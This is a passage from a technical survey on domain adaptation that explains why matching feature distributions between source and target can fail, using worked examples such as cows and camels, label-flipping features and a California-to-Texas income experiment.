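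If the learner may use only shape, then opt = 0.10, λ = 0.20 and r = 1, and the bound is 0.30 + ε. The true risk is 0.10. The bound is loose because step 2 adds the errors of h and f* to bound their disagreement, although here they are the same rule and never disagree. Nobody can compute the bound in advance either, because λ and f* depend on the target's labels.

### Rules that depend on a few directions

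Many simple rules are not sparse. The average brightness of a photograph is a single number, but it depends on every pixel. The first layer of a neural network usually mixes all its inputs, so a rule that uses only three input columns may depend on all of the layer's outputs.

Aaronson and colleagues therefore prove a second version for rules of the form f(x) = g(Wx), where W is a matrix with k rows, so the rule depends on the input only through k weighted sums. The set A is now the subspace spanned by the rows of both the true rule's matrix and the learned rule's matrix, and the projection of the input onto A must have the same distribution in source and target. The transfer proof is unchanged, and so is the noisy-label bound, except that ρ is computed on the projections.

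This version needs more data because there are infinitely many matrices W, whereas there are only finitely many ways to choose k columns out of n. The VC dimension can be infinite even when g is one fixed function. In the counterexample, g(z) is 1 when the integer part of z is odd and 0 otherwise. If m points lie on one axis at distances 2, 4, 8 and so on, we can choose a unit vector w whose component along that axis has the desired labels as its binary digits. Multiplying by 2^i moves the i-th digit to just before the binary point, where it determines whether the integer part is odd. For any labelling of these points, however large m is, the class therefore contains a rule that fits it, so fitting the training data gives no evidence about new cases.

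The VC dimension is finite if g combines a fixed number of polynomial inequalities. This includes classifiers built from networks with ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. For fixed k and a fixed form of g, the paper's bound grows in proportion to n, whereas the corresponding term for sparse rules grows with log n. Going from a thousand inputs to a million multiplies that part of the bound by a thousand instead of doubling it. Linear growth is unavoidable in general, since even half-spaces through the origin, where k = 1, have VC dimension n.

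### Predicting income in California and Texas

Aaronson and colleagues also tested how sparsity relates to target accuracy on US census data, where the task was to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They trained on 81,451 people from California and tested on 58,797 from Texas, using 2024 survey data restricted to the 30 occupations most common in California. Turning each category into its own column gave them 711 columns, of which only 287 came from the features that the benchmark's designers had chosen for predicting income.

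The model was logistic regression with an L1 penalty, which adds a multiple of the sum of the absolute values of the weights to the training loss and sets many weights to exactly zero. The experiment covered 17 penalty strengths, each with five random splits of the Californian data into training and validation sets. The table gives a selection of the results. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on high and low earners, and an active column is one with a nonzero weight.

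| Active columns (average) | Balanced accuracy, California validation | Balanced accuracy, Texas |
|---|---|---|
| 8.0 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 52.2 | 86.7% | 86.1% |
| 101.6 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 310.8 | 87.7% | 86.5% |
| 535.8 | 87.7% | 85.9% |
| 671.8 | 87.7% | 82.9% |
| 701.8 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

Accuracy in Texas peaks at about 101 columns and then falls by 9.5 percentage points. This fall does not show up in the Californian validation data. From 164 columns upwards, validation accuracy changes by about a tenth of a point, which is less than its variation between random splits. Someone who picked the model with the highest validation score would have chosen one with about 449 columns, which gets 86.2% in Texas, close to the best result. But based on the validation scores, they would have had little reason to prefer it to the model that gets 77.3%.

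The paper also measures how much each column's distribution differs between the states. The largest difference among the active columns rises at around 100 columns, where accuracy in Texas stops improving. The paper warns that this does not verify the condition in its theorems, because the columns were compared one at a time and the features used by the true rule are unknown. It claims only an association between sparsity and accuracy in the new state. The encoding may also have contributed to the drop. Each state was encoded separately and categories found only in Texas were discarded, so a Texan in such a category has zeros in all of that variable's columns, probably unlike any Californian.

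### Why the best source predictor follows the background

Even unlimited source data and a perfect search over all functions of shape and background would produce a predictor that follows the background. Cows and camels are equally common and the two features are independent given the label, so by Bayes' theorem their log-odds add up:

log [P(cow given both features) / P(camel given both features)] = ±2.20 ± 2.94.

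The best source predictor from both features adds two numbers, log(0.90/0.10) = 2.20 for shape and log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 for background. Each has a plus sign if the feature indicates a cow and a minus sign if it indicates a camel. For a cow-shaped animal on sand, the sum is 2.20 − 2.94, which is negative, so the predictor outputs "camel", and 68% of such source photographs do show a camel. The background has the larger number, so it determines the sign of the sum whenever the two features disagree. The predictor therefore makes the same predictions as one that uses the background alone, and it fails on the target.

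Training has worked correctly here, because background is the better evidence in the source. More source data would only confirm this. The best predictor would follow shape if shape matched the label more than 95% of the time. If shape always matched the label, its log-odds would be infinite and background would add nothing.

### Why training uses the background even when shape is perfect

The log-odds don't explain why neural networks often rely on the background even when the object's shape fully determines the label. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) investigated the reason using deliberately easy tasks. In these tasks, the invariant features determine the label perfectly and have the same distribution in every environment. The spurious feature takes only two values in training and is independent of the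 invariant features given the label. The input lists all the features separately.

Nagarajan and colleagues' simplest case has one invariant feature equal to the label, ±1, and one spurious feature that is also ±1 and usually matches the label. The training data then occupy the four corners of a square. The max-margin classifier, which is the linear separator farthest from its nearest training points, splits the square down the middle and ignores the spurious feature, however strong the correlation. The failure of real models must therefore come from something this case leaves out, and Nagarajan and colleagues identified two such causes.

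They call the first geometric skew. On real images, a linear classifier needs larger weights to separate more training examples with a fixed margin, perhaps because larger samples contain more hard cases. Let w_all be the smallest weight vector that separates all the examples using only the invariant features, and w_min the smallest that separates only the minority, such as cows on sand and camels on grass. The minority is small, so w_min is much shorter than w_all. Using the background for the majority and something close to w_min for the rest therefore takes smaller weights than using shape for everything, and the max-margin classifier is the one with the smallest weights. With q = ‖w_min‖/‖w_all‖, the weight on the spurious feature satisfies

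1 − 2√q ≤ w_sp ≤ 1/q − 1.

If q = 0.04, the spurious weight is at least 0.6. Reversing the background lowers a case's margin by twice that weight, or at least 1.2, so cases with a margin of 1 become errors. If there is no spurious correlation, q is close to 1 and the upper bound on the spurious weight is close to 0.

The second cause, statistical skew, affects gradient descent even on the four corners. At the start of training all examples have about the same loss, so the first steps increase each feature's weight in proportion to its average agreement with the label. If the background matches the label with probability p, its weight grows in proportion to 2p − 1. Later steps correct this slowly, because by then the loss and its gradients are small. After training for time t, the ratio of the spurious contribution to the invariant one is at most of order log(p/(1 − p))/log t. For p = 0.95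 the numerator is again 2.94. Halving this bound requires squaring the training time.

One experiment isolated statistical skew in neural networks by making two copies of each image, one with a spurious feature that matched the label and one with a feature that contradicted it. The matching copies were then duplicated until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates add no new points, so they leave the geometry unchanged. Networks trained on the unbalanced set were still more vulnerable to changes in the spurious feature, both on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. For linear models on the easy tasks, the two skews seem to fully explain reliance on the spurious feature, since the upper bounds show that this reliance disappears without them. The paper predicts that deep networks on real data will fail in other ways too.

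### Regularisation and validation on the source

A preference for small weights also drives the results in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025). The paper studies linear regression where the label depends only on a core feature and noise, and a spurious feature is correlated with the core feature. To measure reliance on the spurious feature, Bombari and Mondelli replace the core feature with an unrelated one (for example, a boat with a truck, keeping the blue water) and compute the covariance between the model's output and the original label.

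Without regularisation, and with more examples than dimensions, this covariance is zero on average. It becomes positive under a ridge penalty, which adds a multiple of the sum of squared weights to the loss. Suppose two columns are almost identical. Putting a weight of 1 on one column gives a sum of squares of 1, while splitting it equally between the two gives ¼ + ¼ = ½, so the ridge penalty favours using both. An L1 penalty is the same either way. This may partly explain why stronger L1 regularisation was associated with better results in Texas, although the two studies differ in many other ways.

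Ridge regularisation often lowers the error on new source data. Bombari and Mondelli prove that, with enough data per dimension and uncorrelated core features of equal variance, the penalty strength that minimises source test loss lies in a range where the model relies on the spurious feature and does so more as the penalty increases. Tuning the penalty on held-out source data therefore selects a model that uses the spurious feature.

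Removing the penalty doesn't solve the problem for large models. The paper also shows that a network with a fixed random first layer and many more parameters than training examples behaves like linear regression with a ridge penalty, even when the explicit penalty is zero. In the paper's experiments, a two-layer network trained on coloured digits and on photographs of boats and trucks still relied on the spurious feature with almost no regularisation.

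### What the network learns first

Spurious features are often simpler than invariant ones. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) study data where the label is the XOR of two input bits and a third bit matches the label in all but a small share s of examples. The XOR rule makes no errors, so a perfect search on enough source data would find it. They ask what a two-layer ReLU network learns when trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights on one batch of examples at a time.

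The network learns the third bit first, and exponentially fast. An example affects the next update less as the network classifies it more confidently, so the majority examples soon contribute very little and the network learns the XOR rule more slowly. If s shrinks fast enough as the number of input bits grows, accuracy tends to 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority. This happens even with about as much data as the network would need to learn XOR if the third bit were uninformative. The theorem on sparse rules doesn't apply to such a network, because the network misclassifies the minority examples in its training data.

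If s stays fixed, the network can eventually learn the XOR rule from the misclassified minority. In a simplified model with one neuron, confidence in the third bit settles at log((1 − s)/s), which for s = 5% is 2.94, the same as for the background. The XOR component then grows exponentially at a rate of 2s(1 − s) · log((1 − s)/s). This rate is 0.28 for s = 5% and 0.014 for s = 0.1%, so growth is about twenty times slower with the rarer counterexamples. In simulations with a large enough s, the full network reached high accuracy on both groups, but some neurons still responded mainly to the third bit. There is still no full proof for fixed s.

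*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) has a similar theorem about early training for a linearised network, provided the spurious feature is sufficiently simple compared with the core one.

Training settings can change how much a network relies on a shortcut feature. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, trained networks on coloured digits and found that they learned the colour (the shortcut) before the digit (the core feature). Adding random noise to the images increased reliance on colour, and using smaller batches reduced it. Their theory, which assumes that the network already contains separate parts for the two features, predicts that gradient descent on the full dataset favours the shortcut and SGD on small batches favours the core feature.

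This seems to conflict with LaBonte and Muthukumar's result that SGD favours the shortcut, but their proof requires batches large enough to make the randomness of the updates negligible, so their SGD is closer to the full-dataset case of Li and colleagues. In the coloured-digit experiments of *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025), large updates repeatedly reset a neuron's growing use of the colour, presumably because of examples whose colour contradicts their label. Wang, He and Cui (2026) show in *From Objectives to What Models Learn* that some penalties remove a shortcut completely at a finite strength, while others only shrink it.

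Changing the training objective doesn't necessarily help either. *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation* (Zhou, Bi and colleagues, 2026) examines an objective that rewards compact, well-separated representations of the classes. In the paper's model, one feature always equals the label and another differs from it with a probability that varies between environments. A classifier trained on the second feature has an error equal to that probability. If the probability is 1% in the source and 99% in the target, the error rises from 1% to 99%, even though every combination of features occurs in both environments.

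A representation built on the unstable feature can score almost as high on this objective as one built on the stable feature, because its score approaches the maximum as that feature's source error shrinks. The stable feature still scores strictly higher whenever the unstable one is imperfect in the source, so the failure occurs only if training stops slightly short of the optimum. Zhou and colleagues also trained an image network with this objective on Waterbirds, where 95% of the training images show waterbirds on water or landbirds on land. On test images with the opposite pairing, the network classified 57.07% of the landbirds and 10.90% of the waterbirds correctly.

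## Why matching feature distributions between source and target is not enough

The training methods in the previous section used only source data. In domain adaptation the user also has unlabelled target inputs, which show whether a feature has the same distribution there. One way to look for the invariant feature is therefore to learn a φ whose distribution is the same in both environments, while keeping the source risk low. A feature that determines the label and behaves the same everywhere will pass this test, but spurious features can pass it too. The background of the animal photographs passes because it suggests a cow in half the photographs from each environment.

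### How the matching works

Most of these methods solve some version of

minimise R_s(g(φ(X))) + α · dist(P_s(φ), P_t(φ)) over φ and g,

where dist is a distance between distributions and α sets its weight. Wu and colleagues call the approach domain invariant projection. Its variants differ mainly in the distance. Two common choices appear in *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a paper on a software library for handling differences between data sources. Maximum mean discrepancy compares the averages of a large family of functions of the feature, and CORAL compares only means and variances.

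The best-known variant is the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), described by Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*. It has three parts. The first computes φ, the second predicts the label from φ, and the third, the domain classifier, predicts from φ whether an example comes from the source or the target. Training adjusts the domain classifier to reduce its error, and adjusts φ to increase that error. A "gradient reversal layer" between φ and the domain classifier passes the features forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by a negative number on the way back, so gradient descent can train all three parts at once. If the domain classifier ends up no better than guessing, it has not detected any difference between the two feature distributions.

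Matching feature distributions can work well. In one standard benchmark, the source is MNIST and the target is handwritten digits laid over colour photographs. According to Johansson and colleagues, earlier work had reached over 55% target accuracy with source data alone, over 80% after adding unlabelled target data, and over 95% with target labels. But Ganin and colleagues reported that their matching method failed when the source was MNIST and the target was SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

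### The bound behind the method

Ganin and colleagues derived their method from a theorem on target error. In the 2010 version by Ben-David and colleagues, every rule h in a class H satisfies

R_t(h) ≤ R_s(h) + D + λ.

Here D compares how often two rules disagree in the source with how often they disagree in the target, and takes the largest difference over all pairs of rules in H. (The usual notation is ½ d_HΔH.) As in the earlier bound for noisy labels, λ is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single rule in H achieves. The proof is also the same, except for the step from source to target. If h* is the rule that achieves λ, the definition of D gives P_t(h ≠ h*) ≤ P_s(h ≠ h*) + D, where the earlier proof used the ratio ρ. Therefore

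R_t(h) ≤ R_t(h*) + P_t(h ≠ h*) ≤ R_t(h*) + P_s(h ≠ h*) + D ≤ R_t(h*) + R_s(h) + R_s(h*) + D,

and R_s(h*) + R_t(h*) = λ.

D is never larger than the total variation distance, because it covers only events of the form "these two rules disagree". It is also easier to estimate, since unlabelled samples are enough if H has a finite VC dimension. In practice, people train a domain classifier and convert its error e into a closely related divergence, 2(1 − 2e), which ranges from 0 to 2. For the animal photographs, the best domain classifier labels a photograph "source" when shape and background agree. It is wrong on 14% of source photographs and 18% of target ones, so e = 0.16 and the divergence is 1.36. With the background alone, it does no better than chance, so e = 0.5 and the divergence is 0.

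Matching methods reduce the first two terms of the bound but do not reduce λ, even though Ganin and colleagues acknowledge that λ has to be low.

### λ is unobservable and can grow during training

Computing λ requires target labels, which the user doesn't have. *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (2024) points out that even the sample version of λ requires them. Replacing λ with a cross-domain error, which measures how badly the labelling rule of one environment does in the other, doesn't remove the need for target labels. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* reports the same difficulty for bounds on weighted averages of predictors.

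An unknown λ would be less of a problem if training left it alone. But the theorem assumes a class H that is fixed in advance, and matching methods change φ as they train. Johansson and colleagues consider two ways to apply the theorem:

- H can contain everything that the whole network could compute from the raw input. Then λ may well be small, but D compares the raw inputs, and no amount of matching reduces it.
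- H can contain only the rules g(φ) for the φ that training has found. Then matching does reduce D. But these rules are a subset of what the whole network could compute, so λ is at least as large as before and may be much larger.

The theorem never gives the small D of the second version together with the small λ of the first.

In the extreme case, φ gives every input the same value, so the source and target feature distributions match perfectly but the features can't be used to predict anything. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) note in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* that this would usually show up as a high source risk, so they constructed an example in which the distributions match perfectly, the source risk is zero and the target risk is 1.

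### A perfect match with the labels reversed

In this example the input is a single number x, uniform on (−1, 0) in the source and on (1, 2) in the target. In both environments the label is 1 if x is between −½ and 3/2, and 0 otherwise. The rule that outputs 1 only on that interval makes no errors, so λ = 0 for the class of interval rules.

Now let φ(x) = x + 1 for x ≤ 0 and φ(x) = x − 1 for x > 0. This shifts both environments onto the interval (0, 1):

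| Input x | Environment | Label | φ(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to −½ | Source | 0 | 0 to ½ |
| −½ to 0 | Source | 1 | ½ to 1 |
| 1 to 3/2 | Target | 1 | 0 to ½ |
| 3/2 to 2 | Target | 0 | ½ to 1 |

The feature is uniform on (0, 1) in both environments, so every distance between the two distributions is 0. But at each feature value, the source label is the opposite of the target label. Whatever a rule g outputs there, it is right in one environment and wrong in the other. Therefore

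R_s(g(φ)) + R_t(g(φ)) = 1 for every g.

Lowering the rule's error on the source raises its error on the target, and a rule with no source errors gets every target example wrong.

The theorem still holds, because the mapping has raised λ from 0 to 1. Before the mapping, D was 1, because an interval rule that outputs 1 throughout the source and 0 throughout the target disagrees with "always 0" on every source case and no target case. After the mapping, D is 0. For a rule with no source errors, the bound is therefore 1 both before and after. Matching has lowered D, which the user can measure, but raised λ, which they can't, by the same amount.

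A different φ, which still maps x to x + 1 on the source but maps x to 2 − x on the target, would have worked. It reflects the target as well as shifting it. The feature is again uniform on (0, 1) in both environments, and now the label is 1 exactly when φ(x) is above ½ in both. Source risk and distance are zero for both this map and the first one, so the objective has the same value for both, although the target risk is 0 for this map and 1 for the first.

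### Two coordinates that both look invariant

Matching feature distributions can also fail when φ is a simple map. In an example from Johansson and colleagues, φ only has to select one of two input columns. The inputs are points (x1, x2) in the square from −1 to 1, and the label is 1 if x2 > 0 and 0 otherwise. In the source, the points are uniform on the upper-left and lower-right quadrants, so the two coordinates have opposite signs. In the target, they are uniform on the other two quadrants, so the coordinates have the same sign.

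Taken alone, each coordinate is uniform between −1 and 1 in both environments. Both therefore match perfectly, and both predict the source labels perfectly:

- With φ = x2, the rule "1 if x2 > 0" has a risk of 0 in the source and 0 in the target.
- With φ = x1, the source label is 1 exactly when x1 < 0, because the signs are opposite. The rule "1 if x1 < 0" has a source risk of 0. In the target, the label is 1 exactly when x1 > 0, so the same rule has a risk of 1.

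(The paper prints the threshold as z > 0 for both coordinates, which would be wrong on every source case for x1.)

Distribution matching assumes that a jointly invariant feature exists, and here x2 is one, because it determines the label exactly and P(x2) is the same in both environments. Johansson and colleagues point out that such a feature is necessary for distribution matching to work reliably, but not sufficient for any method. The source and target supports do not overlap in the full input space, so the rule "1 if x1 < 0" explains the source labels equally well.

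*On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) gives a way to quantify this. It starts from a prior probability distribution over possible adaptation problems and derives the lowest target error that any learner can achieve:

1 − E_t[max over y of P(Y = y given x and all the available data)].

Suppose the two rules are equally likely before we see the data. They fit the source equally well and disagree on every target point, so each target label is still 50/50 afterwards. The lowest achievable expected error is therefore ½, and choosing a coordinate at random already achieves it. We could do better only if we had a prior reason to favour x2.

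In the cows and camels example, matching feature distributions and then minimising the source risk selects the wrong feature. Shape and background together fail the matching test because they agree far more often in the source than in the target. Apart from constants, the only features of the two that pass are shape alone and background alone. Minimising the source risk then selects the background, which has a source risk of 5%, compared with 10% for shape. ERM would have chosen the same predictor without the unlabelled target photographs, so they have not helped.

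### Label-flipping features

Wu and colleagues use the term "label-flipping feature" for what goes wrong in these examples. For a feature f and a label y, take the correlation between f(X) and the indicator that is 1 if Y = y and 0 otherwise. The feature is label-flipping if, for some y, this correlation has opposite signs in source and target:

ρ_s(f(X), 1[Y = y]) · ρ_t(f(X), 1[Y = y]) < 0.

In Zhao and colleagues' example, the correlation between φ(x) and label 1 is about +0.87 in the source and −0.87 in the target. For the coordinate x1, the correlation is negative in the source and positive in the target.

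With more than two labels, the flip can be any reshuffling. Wu and colleagues prove that there are environments with equally common labels in which the φ from perfect matching satisfies

P_s(φ given Y = y) = P_t(φ given Y = π(y)),

where π swaps at least some of the labels. For example, a φ could place the target's 3s where the source has its 8s, and the target's 8s where the source has its 3s. If both digits are equally common, the overall distribution of φ doesn't change.

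A feature's risk can rise on the target even if its correlation with the label doesn't reverse. If the background matched the label in 60% of target photographs instead of 10%, its correlation with the label would still be positive and its distribution would still match the source, but the risk of predicting from it would rise from 5% on the source to 40% on the target.

### Merging inputs can change the label rule

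In both counterexamples P(Y given X) is stable: one labelling rule covers source and target. Yet P(Y given φ) changes. This can happen whenever φ is not invertible, meaning that it gives the same value to different inputs. The probability of a label at a feature value z is then an average over all the inputs that φ maps to z:

P_t(Y = y given z) = Σ P(Y = y given x) · P_t(x) / Σ P_t(x), where both sums are over all x with φ(x) = z.

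P(Y = y given x) is the same in the source and the target, but the weights P_t(x) are specific to the target. The source average uses the source's own weights, so it can differ. In Zhao and colleagues' example, the feature value 0.75 comes from x = −0.25, which has label 1 and occurs only in the source, and from x = 1.75, which has label 0 and occurs only in the target.

The clinics from earlier show that matching can do harm even when the original feature was fine. The density of the shadow has the same label rule at every clinic, but its distribution differs because faint shadows are more common at the target clinic. A strong enough penalty removes density and leaves only the presence of a shadow, which every patient has. The probability of illness given a shadow is 0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 91.2% at the source clinic and 0.40 × 0.98 + 0.60 × 0.30 = 57.2% at the target clinic, so the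 label rule is no longer invariant. The best source predictor from the new feature always predicts "ill". Its target risk is 42.8%, compared with 18.8% for the predictor that used density. *From Approximation to Emergence* makes the general point that information about the environment can also be information about the label, and that removing it can raise λ.

The label rule still holds if φ is invertible, since each feature value then comes from a single input. But an invertible φ can't create support overlap that the inputs lack, and creating that overlap is the main reason for learning φ. The rule also holds if φ merges only inputs with the same label probabilities, as x2 does. This is the sufficiency condition, which can't be verified from unlabelled target data.

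### Two bounds with an explicit term for the label rule

Zhao and colleagues replace λ by a direct comparison of the label rules. For two labels, let f_s(z) and f_t(z) be the probabilities of label 1 at feature value z in the source and in the target. Their bound is

R_t(h) ≤ R_s(h) + D′ + min(E_s|f_s − f_t|, E_t|f_s − f_t|),

where D′ extends D to rules that output probabilities. This is close to the total variation bound given earlier, with a smaller divergence that unlabelled samples can estimate. The paper states it for any class H, but the proof applies D′ to f_s and f_t themselves, so H has to contain them. Without that condition the bound can fail. If H contained only the rule "always 0", D′ would be 0. With a shared labelling function the last term would be 0 too, and the bound would then imply that label 1 is never more common in the target than in the source.

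Zhao and colleagues add that the last term vanishes under covariate shift, so matching the distributions and fitting the source would be enough. This is true if the distributions being matched are those of X itself. For a learned φ, the term can be as large as 1, as their counterexample shows.

Johansson and colleagues' bound, described earlier as a combination of reweighting and a penalty for missing support, is

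R_t(g(φ)) ≤ E_s[w(φ) · ℓ(g(φ), Y)] + M · d_supp + η.

Here w is the reweighting factor and d_supp is the amount of missing support. The last term is the change in expected loss due to the change in the label rule, averaged over target feature values:

η = E_t[expected loss at φ under P_t(Y given φ) − expected loss at φ under P_s(Y given φ)].

Unlike the other two bounds, this one adds nothing for a difference in frequencies where the source has enough data. For the clinics with shadow density as the feature, the first term is 18.8% and the other two are zero, so the bound equals the target risk and gives no reason to discard the density. Johansson and colleagues conjecture that η tends to be larger the less invertible φ is, and suggest adding a loss for failing to reconstruct the input from φ.

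The next table gives the terms for the examples in this section. The density ratio is 1 in all of them, so the weighted source loss equals the source risk.

| Feature and predictor | Source risk | D, D′ and d_supp | λ | Zhao and colleagues' label-rule term | η | Target risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted number, perfect on the source | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Coordinate x1, perfect on the source | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
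| Background | 0.05 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Shape | 0.10 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |

The user can estimate only the source risk and the divergences, and on these measures the background looks better than shape. The three columns that would reveal the problem all require target labels.

### Replies and repairs

Some methods try to match the joint distribution of φ and Y, using predicted labels where the real ones are missing. *Learning from imperfect quantum data via unsupervised domain adaptation with classical shadows* (2026) uses one such method, CDAN. Its domain classifier receives the features multiplied by the predicted class probabilities, with less weight on uncertain predictions. *Joint Distribution Alignment for Universal Domain Adaptation* (2026) assigns provisional labels to target examples in stages, when each environment may have classes that the other lacks.

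Using predicted labels in the matching can help when the feature distributions don't match exactly, for example by keeping separate clusters apart. But it can't help detect a feature whose distribution already matches and whose relationship to the label flips between source and target. The prediction is a function of φ, so if φ has the same distribution in both environments, the pair of φ and the prediction does too. With the coordinate x1 as φ, this pair has the same distribution in both environments, yet every target prediction is wrong.

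*DeconDTN-Toolkit* cites a 2021 result by Veitch and colleagues that the right kind of matching depends on the causal direction. One should match P(φ) if the input causes the label, and P(φ given Y) if the label causes the input. But even the right kind of matching is not enough. In the two-coordinate example, the input determines the label, so one should match P(φ), and x1 already has the same distribution in source and target. *Joint Contrastive-Adversarial Representation Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) combines adversarial matching with a contrastive loss, which keeps related inputs close together in the feature space and unrelated ones apart, and bounds the statistical and approximation errors of this training stage. But both losses use examples without class labels, so they can't determine which label belongs to which target cluster.

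A second group of replies keeps the guarantee by adding assumptions. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) reweights the source data by a density ratio computed on learned features φ. One of its theorems assumes that φ is strictly sufficient for the label, which rules out the problem of merged inputs. Its other analysis allows an imperfect φ and adds a term to the bound for the distance between φ and an ideal representation.

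The most direct fix is to obtain some target labels. *Discriminative Active Learning for Domain Adaptation* (Zhou, Shui and colleagues, 2020) describes the label-rule term as impossible to measure without them. Its method first matches the feature distributions, then requests labels for the target examples on which the classifier is uncertain and which look least like the source, and finally retrains. When only a small number of target examples could be labelled, this gave higher accuracy than labelling randomly chosen ones. Very few labels may be enough if the candidate rules differ sharply. A single labelled target point would decide between x1 and x2, because the two rules disagree on every target point.

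Wu and colleagues show what a user can do without target labels if they already have one classifier they trust. Let h_inv be a classifier whose output is class-conditionally invariant, and suppose that the label frequencies are the same in both environments. Then for any other classifier h,

R_t(h) − R_s(h) differs from P_t(h ≠ h_inv) − P_s(h ≠ h_inv) by at most 2R_s(h_inv).

This holds because, in each environment, the risk of h differs from its rate of disagreement with h_inv by at most the risk of h_inv, which is the same in both environments. In the animal photographs example, let h_inv be the shape predictor and h the background predictor. They disagree on 14% of source photographs and 82% of target ones, a rise of 0.68, and 2R_s(h_inv) is 0.20. The target risk of the background predictor is therefore between 0.05 + 0.68 − 0.20 = 0.53 and 0.05 + 0.68 + 0.20 = 0.93, and its true value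 is 0.90. The user can thus conclude, without target labels, that the background predictor does worse than random guessing on the target. But this conclusion depends on shape being the stable feature, and the same unlabelled photographs are also compatible with a target in which shape is not stable.

Their repaired method, JointDIP, matches the joint distribution of φ and a trusted feature φ_inv between source and target during training, so that φ_inv stands in for the missing labels. This excludes the background, because the joint distribution of background and shape differs between the two. It also excludes x1 if φ_inv is x2. Wu and colleagues prove that the resulting φ is class-conditionally invariant if φ and φ_inv are linear, the input is a function of the label plus noise with the same distribution everywhere, all labels are equally common, and φ_inv has a different mean for each label.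 If φ also has at least as many dimensions as φ_inv, JointDIP's target risk is no higher than that of the best classifier built on φ_inv. It can be lower, because φ may include features that are stable between this source and this target but not elsewhere.

JointDIP needs φ_inv as an input, which Wu and colleagues estimate from several labelled source environments. Their guarantees for detection and repair also require that the label frequencies stay the same or that the change is corrected for. Zhao and colleagues prove that if the frequencies differ, even a perfect match between the feature distributions is harmful, because the source and target risks then can't both be low.

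## Guarantees when label frequencies change

The source and target risks can't both be low when the feature distributions match but the label frequencies differ. For the proof, suppose the labels are 0 and 1, P(φ) is the same in both environments, and the prediction Ŷ = g(φ(X)) depends only on φ.

(1) In each environment, the share of cases predicted positive differs from the share that are actually positive by at most the error rate, because any case counted in only one of these shares is an error.

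(2) The share predicted positive is the same number q in both environments, so

|P_t(Y = 1) − P_s(Y = 1)| ≤ |P_t(Y = 1) − q| + |q − P_s(Y = 1)| ≤ R_t + R_s.

If 50% of source cases and 90% of target cases are positive, the two risks add up to at least 0.4. A predictor with no source errors predicts "positive" for half of the target cases, so it gets at least 40% of them wrong. With more than two labels, the total variation distance between the label distributions replaces the difference between the positive rates. If the feature distributions match only approximately, the share of positive predictions, q, can change by at most the total variation distance between them, and the lower bound falls by that distance.

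### The information-theoretic bound

Zhao and colleagues prove a similar result with a different distance. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between two distributions is the average of their Kullback–Leibler divergences from the midpoint between them. With logarithms to base 2 it ranges from 0 to 1, and its square root, d_JS, obeys the triangle inequality. If the label distributions are at least as far apart as the feature distributions, then

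R_s + R_t ≥ ½ · [d_JS(P_s(Y), P_t(Y)) − d_JS(P_s(φ), P_t(φ))]².

The proof again compares the labels with the predictions. The distance between the two label distributions is at most the sum of three distances: from the source labels to the source predictions, from there to the target predictions, and from there to the target labels. The first is at most √R_s and the last is at most √R_t. The middle one is at most the distance between the feature distributions, because applying the same function to two distributions can't move them further apart. Squaring and using (√a + √b)² ≤ 2(a + b) gives the bound.

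For label frequencies of 50% and 90% and a perfect match, this bound is only 0.07. When the match is perfect, the elementary argument always gives a stronger bound, because the Jensen–Shannon divergence never exceeds the total variation distance. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is not the tightest possible. In their example with reversed labels, the label frequencies are equal and the bound is 0, although the risks add up to 1. They also show that using separate feature maps for the source and the target doesn't avoid the problem. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020) extends the bound to any number of labels and to CDAN, which includes predicted labels in the matching.

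Zhao and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that, if label frequencies differ, matching the features and reducing the source error "will only increase the target error". The inequality is a lower bound on the sum of the source and target risks, so a predictor whose total risk is far above the bound can still improve in both environments.

Their experiments show both phases. They trained DANN, the adversarial matching method, on four transfers between MNIST, SVHN and USPS (a set of handwritten digits from US mail), which contain the ten digits in different proportions. Target accuracy rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations, then gradually declined while source accuracy kept rising. This fits the theory, but the digits also look different in the three datasets, so label frequencies may not be the only cause of the decline. Further experiments on artificially unbalanced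 data showed a similar pattern.

### Error rates for each label carry over

Class-conditional invariance avoids this conflict because it lets P(φ) change along with the label frequencies. Since each label's error rate r_y stays the same,

R_t = Σ P_t(Y = y) · r_y.

Take a test that is wrong on 5% of positives and 20% of negatives:

| Share of positives in the target | Target risk |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 20% = 12.5% |
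| 90% | 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5% |
| 10% | 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 20% = 18.5% |

The risk can't exceed 20%, the higher of the two error rates, whatever the label frequencies. A user who knows nothing about the target's label frequencies can therefore guarantee low risk by keeping the higher error rate low.

But a predictor that was good in the source may be a poor choice for the target. When only 10% of cases are positive, always answering "negative" has a risk of 10%, well below the test's 18.5%. To choose a better predictor, the user needs to know the target's label frequencies.

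### Estimating the label frequencies without target labels

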